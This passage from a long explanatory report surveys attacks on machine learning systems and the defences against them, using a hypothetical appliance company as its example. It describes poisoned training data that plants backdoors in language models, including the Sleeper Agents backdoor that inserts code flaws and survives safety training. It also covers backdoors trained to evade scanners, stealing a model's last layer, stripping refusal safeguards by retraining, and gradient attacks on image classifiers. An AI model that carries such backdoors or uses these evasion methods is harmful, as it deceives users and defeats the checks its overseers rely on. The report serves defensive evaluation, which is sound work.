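They also poisoned the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to make it comply with harmful requests. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, they needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make it answer 80% of triggered questions in German (an attack success rate of 80%), whatever the size of the dataset.

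The fine-tuning results are the most relevant to the appliance company, which trains its model on past correspondence. A fraudster could send 90 emails in an afternoon. However, the attacker in these experiments wrote both the questions and the answers, whereas the company's staff write its replies. The fraudster would have to provoke staff into writing the replies he wants, or get a job with a contractor that prepares the training data. Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical it is to poison fine-tuning data than on how practical it is to poison the web.

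### How far the result reaches

The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and it is unclear whether more complicated behaviour would take more poisoned documents. Anthropic limits the claim to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. Souly and colleagues also note that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, which would start with poisoned web text and survive the training a developer does before releasing a model.

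*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes experiments that planted backdoors for agents during pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. The attack success rate rose steadily as models grew from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, with no sign of levelling off. But the payload was fixed text that the model could memorise, and an attacker might want commands that adapt to the computer the agent is using. The experiments also omitted a phase that many developers now add after pretraining, in which they give extra weight to high-quality data.

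### Whether later training removes a backdoor

After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family, including one that made a model insert security flaws into code. The backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

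This result shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that it usually fails. Souly and colleagues point out that Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, not through pretraining data. Hubinger and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, worked best against the backdoors, especially in smaller models.

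Evidence is mixed on whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive later training. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, who tested models of up to 7 billion parameters. Backdoors that produced gibberish survived, but those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. This may be because safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which counteracts the second kind of backdoor, but does not target gibberish.

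Souly and colleagues also tried to remove their own language-switching backdoors by training the models to answer in English even when a question was in German. About 100 examples cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it almost to zero on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. This test favours the defender, because the researchers knew the payload and trained directly against it. Training on unrelated clean data also helped, but took much longer. When the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, the success rate on the Llama model fell almost to zero only after 100,000 clean examples.

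It is also unclear whether backdoors survive later training better in larger models. Hubinger and colleagues found that they do, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite for a different attack, which used posts in public discussions to make a model favour one name over another. A model of 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias after instruction training, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The bias had no secret trigger, so later training may have had more chances to correct it.

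### Filtering data and recording where it came from

A developer can try to filter out poisoned documents before training. If about 250 documents are enough regardless of the dataset's size, an attacker who plants 10,000 succeeds unless the filter removes more than 97.5% of them. The filter would have to remove 99% to leave only 100, the number that failed in the experiments. The attacker can raise both percentages by planting more documents.

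A filter for improbable text would probably catch many gibberish documents, but it would also remove harmless material, because the web is full of odd text. Planted forum posts that praise a product would be much harder to tell from ordinary opinions. Souly and colleagues did not test any filters against their attack. They cite Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), who made a model learn a secret response to a prompt without putting the prompt or the response in the training data. Searching the data for the prompt would not find that attack.

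Provenance records show where data came from and whether anyone has changed it. For image datasets, Carlini and colleagues recommended that the publisher store a cryptographic hash of each image, so that developers can discard any image that no longer matches. An attacker who knows about this defence gains nothing by buying an expired domain, because a replacement image will fail the check. Six of the ten datasets adopted hashes, but three large datasets published after the researchers first released their findings did not include hashes.

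Rejecting images that don't match their original hashes can discard a lot of data. Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images and found 2.9 million still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched. Rejecting the rest would have removed about 60% of the available images. Most of these had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. A looser fingerprint would still match resized images, but attackers can design images to get past it.

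For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested taking the snapshot in random order over 24 hours, which they estimate would protect about 89% of articles. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections from that day. Editors catch an estimated 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Both estimates come from records of past edits, and a determined attacker could do better by choosing quiet pages or repeating an edit from new accounts.

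Neither hashes nor delays help if the bad content looked acceptable when the publisher first collected it. General crawls of the web have no trusted original to compare with and no editor to correct mistakes.

### Scanning the finished model

A company that downloads a model usually cannot see its training data, so it would like to check the model itself for backdoors. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop scanners for this purpose. Competing teams submitted scanners, and the organisers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*.

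The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in the parameters. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off suspicious behaviour. It takes much more computation but was arguably the more successful method in the competition.

Reese and colleagues score scanners mainly by AUC, the chance that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect scanner scores 1.0. The best trigger inversion scanner reached at least 0.91 in 15 of the 17 rounds for which they list results, and 0.86 and 0.71 in the other two.

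A scanner with a high AUC can still miss many backdoored models if the buyer wants few false alarms. Suppose the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.92, the scanner would catch about 76% of backdoored models if it wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones, but only about 37% if it wrongly flagged 1%.

Four teams achieved a perfect AUC in the round on large language models. The organisers then tested those teams' scanners on 12 models they had left out of the competition because the backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. Performance varied widely, and in the worst case it fell to about the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had reduced the AUC by less than 0.05 for the typical scanner. Nobody had designed the 12 backdoors to evade detection, so this was not even an adaptive attack. An attacker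 who can try as often as he likes may be satisfied with a backdoor that works half the time.

One TrojAI team attacked trigger inversion scanners, many of which find a backdoor's trigger by following small changes in the model's output. The team trained backdoors that made those changes less informative. According to Reese and colleagues, the backdoors evaded scanners that rely on those changes and worked as well as before.

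False alarms were a persistent problem because some clean models learn shortcuts that look like backdoors, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Reese and colleagues add that the programme had little opportunity to test advanced attacks and did not cover language models with more than about 7 billion parameters. They consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, even after a scanner has found it.

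Microsoft has since developed Trigger in the Haystack, a backdoor scanner for language models. It has the model generate text that may include memorised poisoned examples, then looks for recurring phrases that might be triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and none of the 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

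Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, most flagged models could be clean if backdoors are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 downloadable models have a backdoor. A scanner with that 1% rate that catches 88% of the backdoored models would correctly flag 88 models and wrongly flag 999.

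The scanner also relies on the model revealing what it memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to it. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, or backdoors that an attacker has trained not to respond to inputs that almost match the trigger.

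Other methods use probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes with an AUC above 0.99 on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. A probe for the wrong signal can miss a backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model in which a harmless trigger, planted in pretraining, causes a switch from English to French. Probes for language still classified the text as English through most of the later stages of processing, because the backdoor's signal travelled separately from the model's usual representation of language.

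### Watching the model as it runs

A company can also look for backdoors while the model is in use. Some services speed up a large model by having a smaller one draft the next few words, which the large model accepts or rejects. When a query contains the trigger, a backdoored model rejects more of the draft because the smaller model doesn't predict the payload. *SpecGuard* (2026) checks for this and reports missing at most 0.3% of triggered queries. Most false alarms came from short answers. The method may fail if the smaller model has the same backdoor, which could happen if one dishonest publisher supplied both models.

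*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents a detector for models that write by filling in blanks instead of from left to right. The researchers set it to give false alarms on 5% of clean prompts, and the actual rate on models without backdoors was between 5.2% and 7.6%. If the appliance company received 1,000 harmless emails a day, staff would have to check 52 to 76 of them.

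### Controlling the supply or inspecting the model

Scanners rely on assumptions about what a backdoor looks like, and an attacker can study a published scanner and plant a backdoor it was not built to find. Controls on who can contribute data do not require defenders to guess the trigger or payload, so I think control over the supply of data and models is the stronger defence at this stage. It is incomplete, however, because nobody controls the web and most companies do not train their own base models.

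The appliance company can check whether its downloaded model matches the publisher's hash. A match rules out tampering after the publisher computed the hash, but the publisher may still have trained the model on poisoned data. The company can reduce that risk somewhat by choosing a publisher that keeps good records of its data sources.

The company has much more control over its fine-tuning data. It could use only emails linked to real orders, and accept no more than five examples from any customer. An attacker who needs 50 poisoned examples would then have to pose as ten paying customers. The company could also leave out emails that arrived after it announced the project, since people who wrote earlier had little reason to poison their emails.

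Scanning the base model is still worthwhile if it takes little effort. If the chance of a backdoor before scanning is one in 1,000, a clean result from a scanner that catches 88% of backdoors reduces it to about one in 8,000. But the 88% applies to simple backdoors like those in the test. If an attacker designed the backdoor to evade the scanner, a clean result may be almost worthless.

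## Experiments on deployment: copied models, leaked data and altered weights

Once the appliance company opens its model to customers, an attacker can send the model questions and study the answers, without having to get anything into the training data. If the company also publishes the parameters, he can retrain the model on his own computer, where the company cannot see him. How well these attacks work depends a great deal on whether he wants to copy the model, extract its training data or remove its refusals.

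### Copying a model

A rival might send the company's chat page 50,000 customer questions, save the replies, and train its own model to write similar ones. The rival's model would have different parameters, but that hardly matters if it answers customers just as well. Other attackers try to recover the original parameters, because an exact copy behaves like the original on every input. Researchers say the rival is aiming for accuracy and the other attackers for fidelity.

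Before 2024, researchers had recovered parameters mainly from small, simple neural networks. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of language models that OpenAI was selling. Before a model chooses its next token, it converts the text so far into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

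scores = W × (list of h numbers)

A vocabulary can contain 100,000 tokens, while h is often a few thousand, so the scores hold much less independent information than their number suggests. When an attacker collects scores for many different prompts, every new set after about the first h is a combination of earlier sets. The attacker can therefore find h by counting the independent sets, and can also use them to recover W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix.

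No provider showed users all the scores. However, some let users make chosen tokens more or less likely, and also displayed the probabilities of the top few tokens. Together, these features were enough to reconstruct the rest. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
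| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two.

The attack was cheap but conspicuous, because recovering ada's last layer took up to 20 million queries. At one query per second, that would take more than seven months. A limit on queries would have been a bigger obstacle than the price, at least for an attacker with a single account.

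After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest, as one option, stopping users from adjusting token probabilities and viewing them in the same query, since having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Even if a service hides the probabilities altogether, an attacker who can still adjust them can recover the scores with about 15 times as many queries.

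Other defences also have drawbacks. Adding noise to the scores can prevent the attack but may make the model less useful. Attackers can easily evade a limit on suspicious queries by using many accounts, unless the provider pools the records of all its users, which creates a privacy risk. Providers can also look for unusual query patterns, but attackers have often evaded such detectors.

The attack recovers only one layer, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend it to the others. They also see no immediate practical harm from the theft of that layer. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists other components that researchers have stolen, including prompts and the decoding algorithm (the rule for choosing each token), but none of these is a working copy of a large model.

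The fixes don't stop the rival from training on replies, which AI companies say has happened on a large scale. The appliance company can hide probabilities, but it has to show customers the text. If it allows 100 messages per account per day, a rival with 50 accounts can still collect 50,000 replies in ten days. The company could watermark its replies by hiding a statistical pattern in their wording. If traces of the pattern survived in the rival's model, they might help the company prove the copying, although the watermark would not prevent it.

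### Working out who was in the training data

Suppose the company fine-tuned its model only on emails from customers injured by an appliance. Anyone who could tell that a particular email was in the data would learn a private fact about its sender, that they had been injured, even if that person already had the text.

In membership inference, the attacker scores each candidate record, for example by how well the model predicts its text, and guesses that records scoring above a threshold were in the training data. Average accuracy is a poor measure of the danger. Suppose two attacks are tested on 1,000 emails that were in the training data and 1,000 that were not. The first classifies 60% of each group correctly, so it correctly picks out 600 emails and wrongly picks out 400. The second picks out only 50 emails that were in the data and one that was not. Its overall accuracy is about 52%,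 but 98% of the emails it picks out were in the training data.

The second attack is the more serious threat to those 50 customers. This is why many researchers now report an attack's true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

The strongest attacks use reference models. To test whether an email was in a company's training data, the attacker trains many models on similar data, some with the email and some without. They measure how well each group predicts the email, then check which group the company's model resembles. This takes a great deal of computation for language models, so most researchers had used weaker attacks, which often did little better than guessing. It was unclear whether the attacks were too weak or language models were hard to attack in this way.

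For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 of them in each main attack. They measured success by AUC, which here shows how well the attack separates records in the training data from others. Guessing scores 0.5, as it does for backdoor scanners.

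When the models trained on each text once, as is common in pretraining, and on an amount of text proportional to their size, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 across seven model sizes. The largest model was one of the least exposed, with an AUC of 0.553, but exposure did not fall steadily with size.

Even the records that the attack ranked highest were often not from the training data. For a model with 140 million parameters, 713 of the top 1,000 had been in the data. Picking at random would have found about 500, because half of all the candidates had been in the data. In a real attack, that share may be much smaller. If it were 1 in 100, a record with equally strong evidence would have about a 2.4% chance of having been in the data.

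Hayes and colleagues also tried to make the model reproduce the 713 records, but it had no meaningful probability of reproducing any of them. Even the most exposed record would have required over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Some earlier studies had reported an AUC of about 0.8, but they compared text from before a model's training cutoff with text from after it, so an attacker could do well by telling old text from new.

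The attacker is weak in this case, because he has to train more than a hundred models and may still do little better than guessing. The result is less reassuring for the appliance company's fine-tuning data, because companies often train on a small dataset several times. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the attack's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. It reached 0.797 for the 140-million-parameter model after ten passes over its data. These were pretraining experiments, so they don't measure the risk from fine-tuning, but they are a good reason to train on each email as few times as possible.

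An average across all records can also hide a few that are badly exposed. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) measured the risk to each photograph separately, using 20,000 image classifiers trained on different halves of CIFAR-10's training photographs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of the training photographs overall, but it identified the most exposed photograph 99.9% of the time. The most exposed photographs were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as a boat on land. A model is more likely to memorise such examples because it can't classify them correctly by following the general pattern.

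Aerni and colleagues illustrate the problem with an absurd "defence" that reveals whether one person was in the data but nothing about anyone else. Its average score is good and improves as the dataset grows, but it gives that person no privacy.

The researchers then retested five defences that had no useful mathematical guarantee. They planted records that were especially likely to be exposed and, where necessary, adapted the attack to the defence. The true positive rate was between 2 and more than 50 times higher than in a test on ordinary photographs. One defence trained its final model only on synthetic images, so that model never saw a real photograph. It looked like one of the most private of the five in the ordinary test, but the attack identified 72% of the planted records. Another defence scrambled the model's confidence in its answers. The researchers used only the labels and got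 almost three times the success rate of the standard attack on ordinary photographs.

The best protection came from the training method behind differential privacy, which limits each record's influence on the model and adds noise. Aerni and colleagues added so little noise that the formal privacy guarantee was meaningless (ε above 100 million). Even so, attacks succeeded at least 5.5 times as often against other defences with similar accuracy. This result comes from a single dataset of small photographs, and the protection largely disappeared when the researchers raised accuracy from 91% to about 92%.

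The same criticism applies to the averages that Hayes and colleagues report, since the AUC can be low even when a few texts are very exposed. At the appliance company, the email most at risk is probably the strangest one. The company could invent some unusual emails, plant some of them in its fine-tuning data and hire a tester to work out which ones it had used. If the tester can identify them reliably, real customers with unusual complaints may be exposed too.

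### Safeguards that have to survive retraining

Once a company publishes its model's parameters, the only safeguards left are those built into them, and refusal training is easy to remove. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few steps of further training, each adjusting the parameters once using a batch of examples, can remove it.

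Researchers have tried to build safeguards that better withstand retraining. Representation Noising, or RepNoise, trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful material resembles random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, another method that prepares a model for attempts to retrain it. Its developers claimed that it could withstand up to 5,000 steps of retraining.

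Qi and colleagues repeated the developers' own attacks with the developers' code and published models. They ran each attack five times with different random choices, such as the order of the training examples. At two of the three settings they tried for RepNoise, the most successful run left the model about as harmful as one with no defence.

The new tests of TAR reran three attacks and scored the model on WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on weapons-related knowledge where guessing scores 25%. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded. In the new tests, the model scored above 60% on the biology questions after the best run of each attack, close to the original model's score. An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so a defence that usually works may offer little protection. The developers had reported an average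 over 28 attacks, which hides this problem.

The safeguards also seemed to hide knowledge rather than remove it. RepNoise lost much of its effect after retraining on only 100 harmless examples, which could not have taught the model anything harmful. For an early version of TAR, changing the question format raised the score from about 25% to more than 45% without retraining. A later version fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless questions about biology.

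Qi and colleagues compare such work to the certification of safes rather than dismissing it as useless. The buyer of a safe rated TL-15 knows that it can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Developers of safeguards could state just as clearly which attacks they tested and for how long. The conference version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claims resistance to "hundreds of steps", not thousands.

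### Leaving the knowledge out

One way to prevent a model from revealing dangerous knowledge is to keep that knowledge out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out biology text that could be misused. A keyword search flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents. The strictest filter discarded all of them, while a more selective one used a small classifier to decide which flagged documents to keep during the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

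They then retrained the models on text of the kind they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout and withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Retraining on unrelated, harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

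Ten thousand steps is far more than earlier tests used, but not many for a determined attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which costs about $170 at $5 per processor-hour. The experiment shows that filtering withstands an attack of this size, but not how much longer it would last against someone willing to spend thousands of dollars.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied passages. A person who can already find the right passage gets less extra help from the model, so this weakness may matter less in that case. The bigger risk is probably an agent that can search for the passages itself.

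The tests measured knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out dangerous work. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original biology exam, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that models could guess from the answer choices alone. They also added false information about the filtered topics to the training data, hoping to make the models harder to retrain. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' exam scores.

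*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Developers usually publish the parameters of such specialised biology models. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral proteins without harming their performance on others. A single adversarial retraining run costs about $50, according to the paper.

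Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering the pretraining data by also adjusting the model, between ordinary training steps, to make it worse at predicting unwanted text. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to match an unfiltered model. If the same ratio applied to the models in *Deep Ignorance*, the cost of an attack would rise from $170 to $3,400. That would deter casual misusers, but not a well-funded group.

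*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model on their own computers may not need to change its parameters to tamper with it, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources. Such attacks mostly bring out knowledge the model already has, so filtering should work better against them than other safeguards do. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues found that manipulating the filtered models' internal activity was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions. They suspect that the models had learned tricks for answering such questions, because the same attacks failed when the models could not compare the answer choices.

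Buyers may struggle to find out what an open-weight model can do without its safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading developers of such models rigorously tested for this. The appliance company would face a similar question if it published its own model. Its emails contain customers' private complaints, though nothing that would help anyone build a weapon. An attacker could then test as many suspected emails as he liked against the published model without leaving a trace in the company's logs.

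## Experiments on use: altered inputs to classifiers

A fraudster who only wants an undeserved refund can alter the photograph he sends to the appliance company, without copying or retraining its model. This kind of attack, called evasion, has the longest experimental record of any attack on machine learning. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of papers on adversarial examples at more than 3,000.

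### Following the gradient

Suppose the fraudster has a photograph of an intact oven and wants the classifier to call it damaged. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the classifier is. With white-box access, he can calculate the gradient of the loss, which shows for every pixel whether making it slightly brighter or darker would increase the loss. He changes all the pixels a little in the harmful direction, recalculates the gradient for the new picture, and repeats:

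new picture = clip(picture + α × sign(gradient of the loss))

Here α is the size of the step, and "sign" keeps only the direction of the change for each pixel. "Clip" keeps each pixel within a fixed limit, ε, of its original value. Researchers often set ε to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. With steps of 2 levels, a pixel that starts at 120 can reach 128 after four steps but no higher. Each change has little effect alone, but a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 contains 3,072 colour values, and the attacker can change them all so that the effects add up.

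In adversarial training, the developer runs the same attack on the current version of the model at each training step, then adjusts the model's parameters so that it classifies the altered pictures correctly. The aim is to minimise the largest loss that an attacker can cause on each training picture within the limit, averaged over all the pictures.

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, report results for the same small network with and without adversarial training. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a gradient attack:

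| Largest change per pixel (of 255 levels) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| 1 | 49.1% | 81.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 77.7% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 68.9% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 49.1% |

The ordinary network fails on pictures altered in ways that nobody would notice. Adversarial training helps a great deal, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by ten points. It also protects less well against changes larger than the limit used in training, and accuracy falls to 12% at 16 levels.

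### Defences that hid the gradient

Most attacks need the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change an input to increase the classifier's error. A defence can therefore look strong just by making the gradient useless. For example, if a defence makes the error change in steps instead of smoothly, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, but the inputs that fool the classifier still exist.

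In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted in 2018. The developers claimed that all nine withstood white-box attacks, but none had a certified guarantee. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that the developers had set for the attacker.

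Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient disappears. The developers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. Athalye and colleagues ran the classifier normally but calculated the gradient as if the encoding changed smoothly with brightness. Accuracy fell to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

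Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its developers had said that attacking many random variations was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random variations, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

The two defences that did not rely on hidden gradients were adversarial training and a close variant of it. Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of about 8 levels. This was far below the 80% claimed for thermometer encoding, but the new attacks did not undermine the 47% figure.

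### Better tests, same result

Developers began to test their defences more carefully. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They examined 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and got around every one, in most cases cutting accuracy to that of an undefended model.

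Some of the 13 defences still hid the gradient. One kept only the largest values in each layer of the network, so tiny changes to a picture made the output change abruptly. The developers had also made mistakes in their adaptive attacks. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without considering how to change it for the new one. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that was a poor guide to misclassification, so even an attack that fully maximised it might have failed. The attacks that worked were simpler than those the developers had tried.

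Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so breaking all 13 does not mean that every published defence fails. However, they reported on every defence they chose. The developers of 12 agreed that the attacks worked, and the developers of the other did not reply.

Combining several weak defences doesn't solve the problem either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks that defeated such combinations with only small changes to the pictures. Developers of language model defences have since repeated many of these mistakes.

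### How to test a defence adaptively

Suppose a supplier offers the appliance company a filter that smooths each photograph before it reaches the classifier. The supplier says the filter removes adversarial changes, and the company hires a tester to check.

The tester first needs a precise threat model. Athalye and colleagues give an example of a testable claim: 90% accuracy against an attacker with full white-box access who can change each pixel by up to 0.031, or about 8 levels. They say the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to query it. The supplier should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power.

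Next, the tester reads the supplier's paper and code to find out what the defence relies on. Complicated defences often depend on only one or two components. This one depends entirely on the filter, so she attacks the filter. If it has no usable gradient, she can calculate the gradient as if the filter left the photograph unchanged, because a smoothed photograph looks much like the original. If the filter is random, she can average the gradient over many runs. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest attack, because it is easier to work out why a simple attack failed.

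A tester should also try several attacks on each photograph, because a real attacker would use whichever one worked. If one attack fools the classifier on 30 photographs out of 100 and another fools it on 30 different ones, the classifier has failed on 60.

The tester then checks that stronger attacks do no worse than weaker ones. An attack with many small steps should beat an attack with one large step, and an attacker who has the model's parameters should beat one who can only send queries. The success rate should rise with the size of the permitted change and reach 100% when there is no limit. Random changes should not succeed where the gradient attack fails. If any of these checks fails, the gradient attack is probably not working properly.

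This check could have exposed thermometer encoding. The developers' own white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, but pictures attackers prepared on a different model reduced it to 67%. But a defence can pass all the checks and still be weak. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that the checks do not identify every case of hidden gradients.

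Finally, the tester publishes her code, and ideally the supplier publishes the defended model, so that others can look for attacks she missed. Only four of the nine defences from 2018 had complete public code when Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues got the code for all 13 defences they examined, sometimes by asking for it. If the supplier changes the filter after the test, the tester has to attack the new version too.

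### Measured progress

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each one must be designed for the defence it targets. A standard set of attacks can still expose many weak defences and make results comparable. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The first two follow the gradient, using different loss functions and adjusting their own step sizes. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth only queries the model, so hiding the gradient does not stop it.

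Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack to rank defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. They run AutoAttack themselves, and if someone finds a stronger attack on a model, they publish the lower score beside the original. They exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run a search each time they classify an image, because AutoAttack may overestimate their robustness.

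The leaderboard's main measure is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly under attack. This is an upper limit on the model's true robustness, since a better attack might break more pictures. Certified methods instead give a lower limit. The table shows leading results on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 levels, and on ImageNet with changes of up to 4:

| Dataset | Date of the work | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
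|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | October 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | March 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | April 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | June 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet | before June 2024 | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet | June 2024 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

These models all build on adversarial training, and defenders have made progress with it. In 2018, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47% against the weaker attacks of the time. But the April 2024 model still misclassifies 26% of the pictures under attack, even though CIFAR-10 has only ten categories.

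The June 2024 results deserve some caution. They come from MeanSparse, a method that Amini and colleagues applied to models that had already undergone adversarial training. When a value inside the network is close to its average, MeanSparse replaces it with the average. This blocks small variations that an attacker could exploit, but it also flattens the gradient for those values. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks gradients, as the broken defences of 2018 did.

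They tested whether this explained the improvement. On a small network, MeanSparse also helped against an attack that uses only queries. They then designed an adaptive attack, which cut robust accuracy from 53.9% to 53.6%, still above the 51.6% of the same network without MeanSparse. This is encouraging, but the developers ran the test themselves and did not run it on the record-setting models, so 73.7% and 59.6% are safer estimates of what defenders have achieved. A ranking in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still puts the April 2024 model first on CIFAR-10.

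Progress on the leaderboard also seems to have stopped. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024. Researchers may have moved on to language models or run out of affordable improvements.

### The price of robustness

Robust models make more mistakes than ordinary classifiers on unaltered inputs. Bunzel compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The June 2024 model gets 6.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, nearly 13 times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary classifier.

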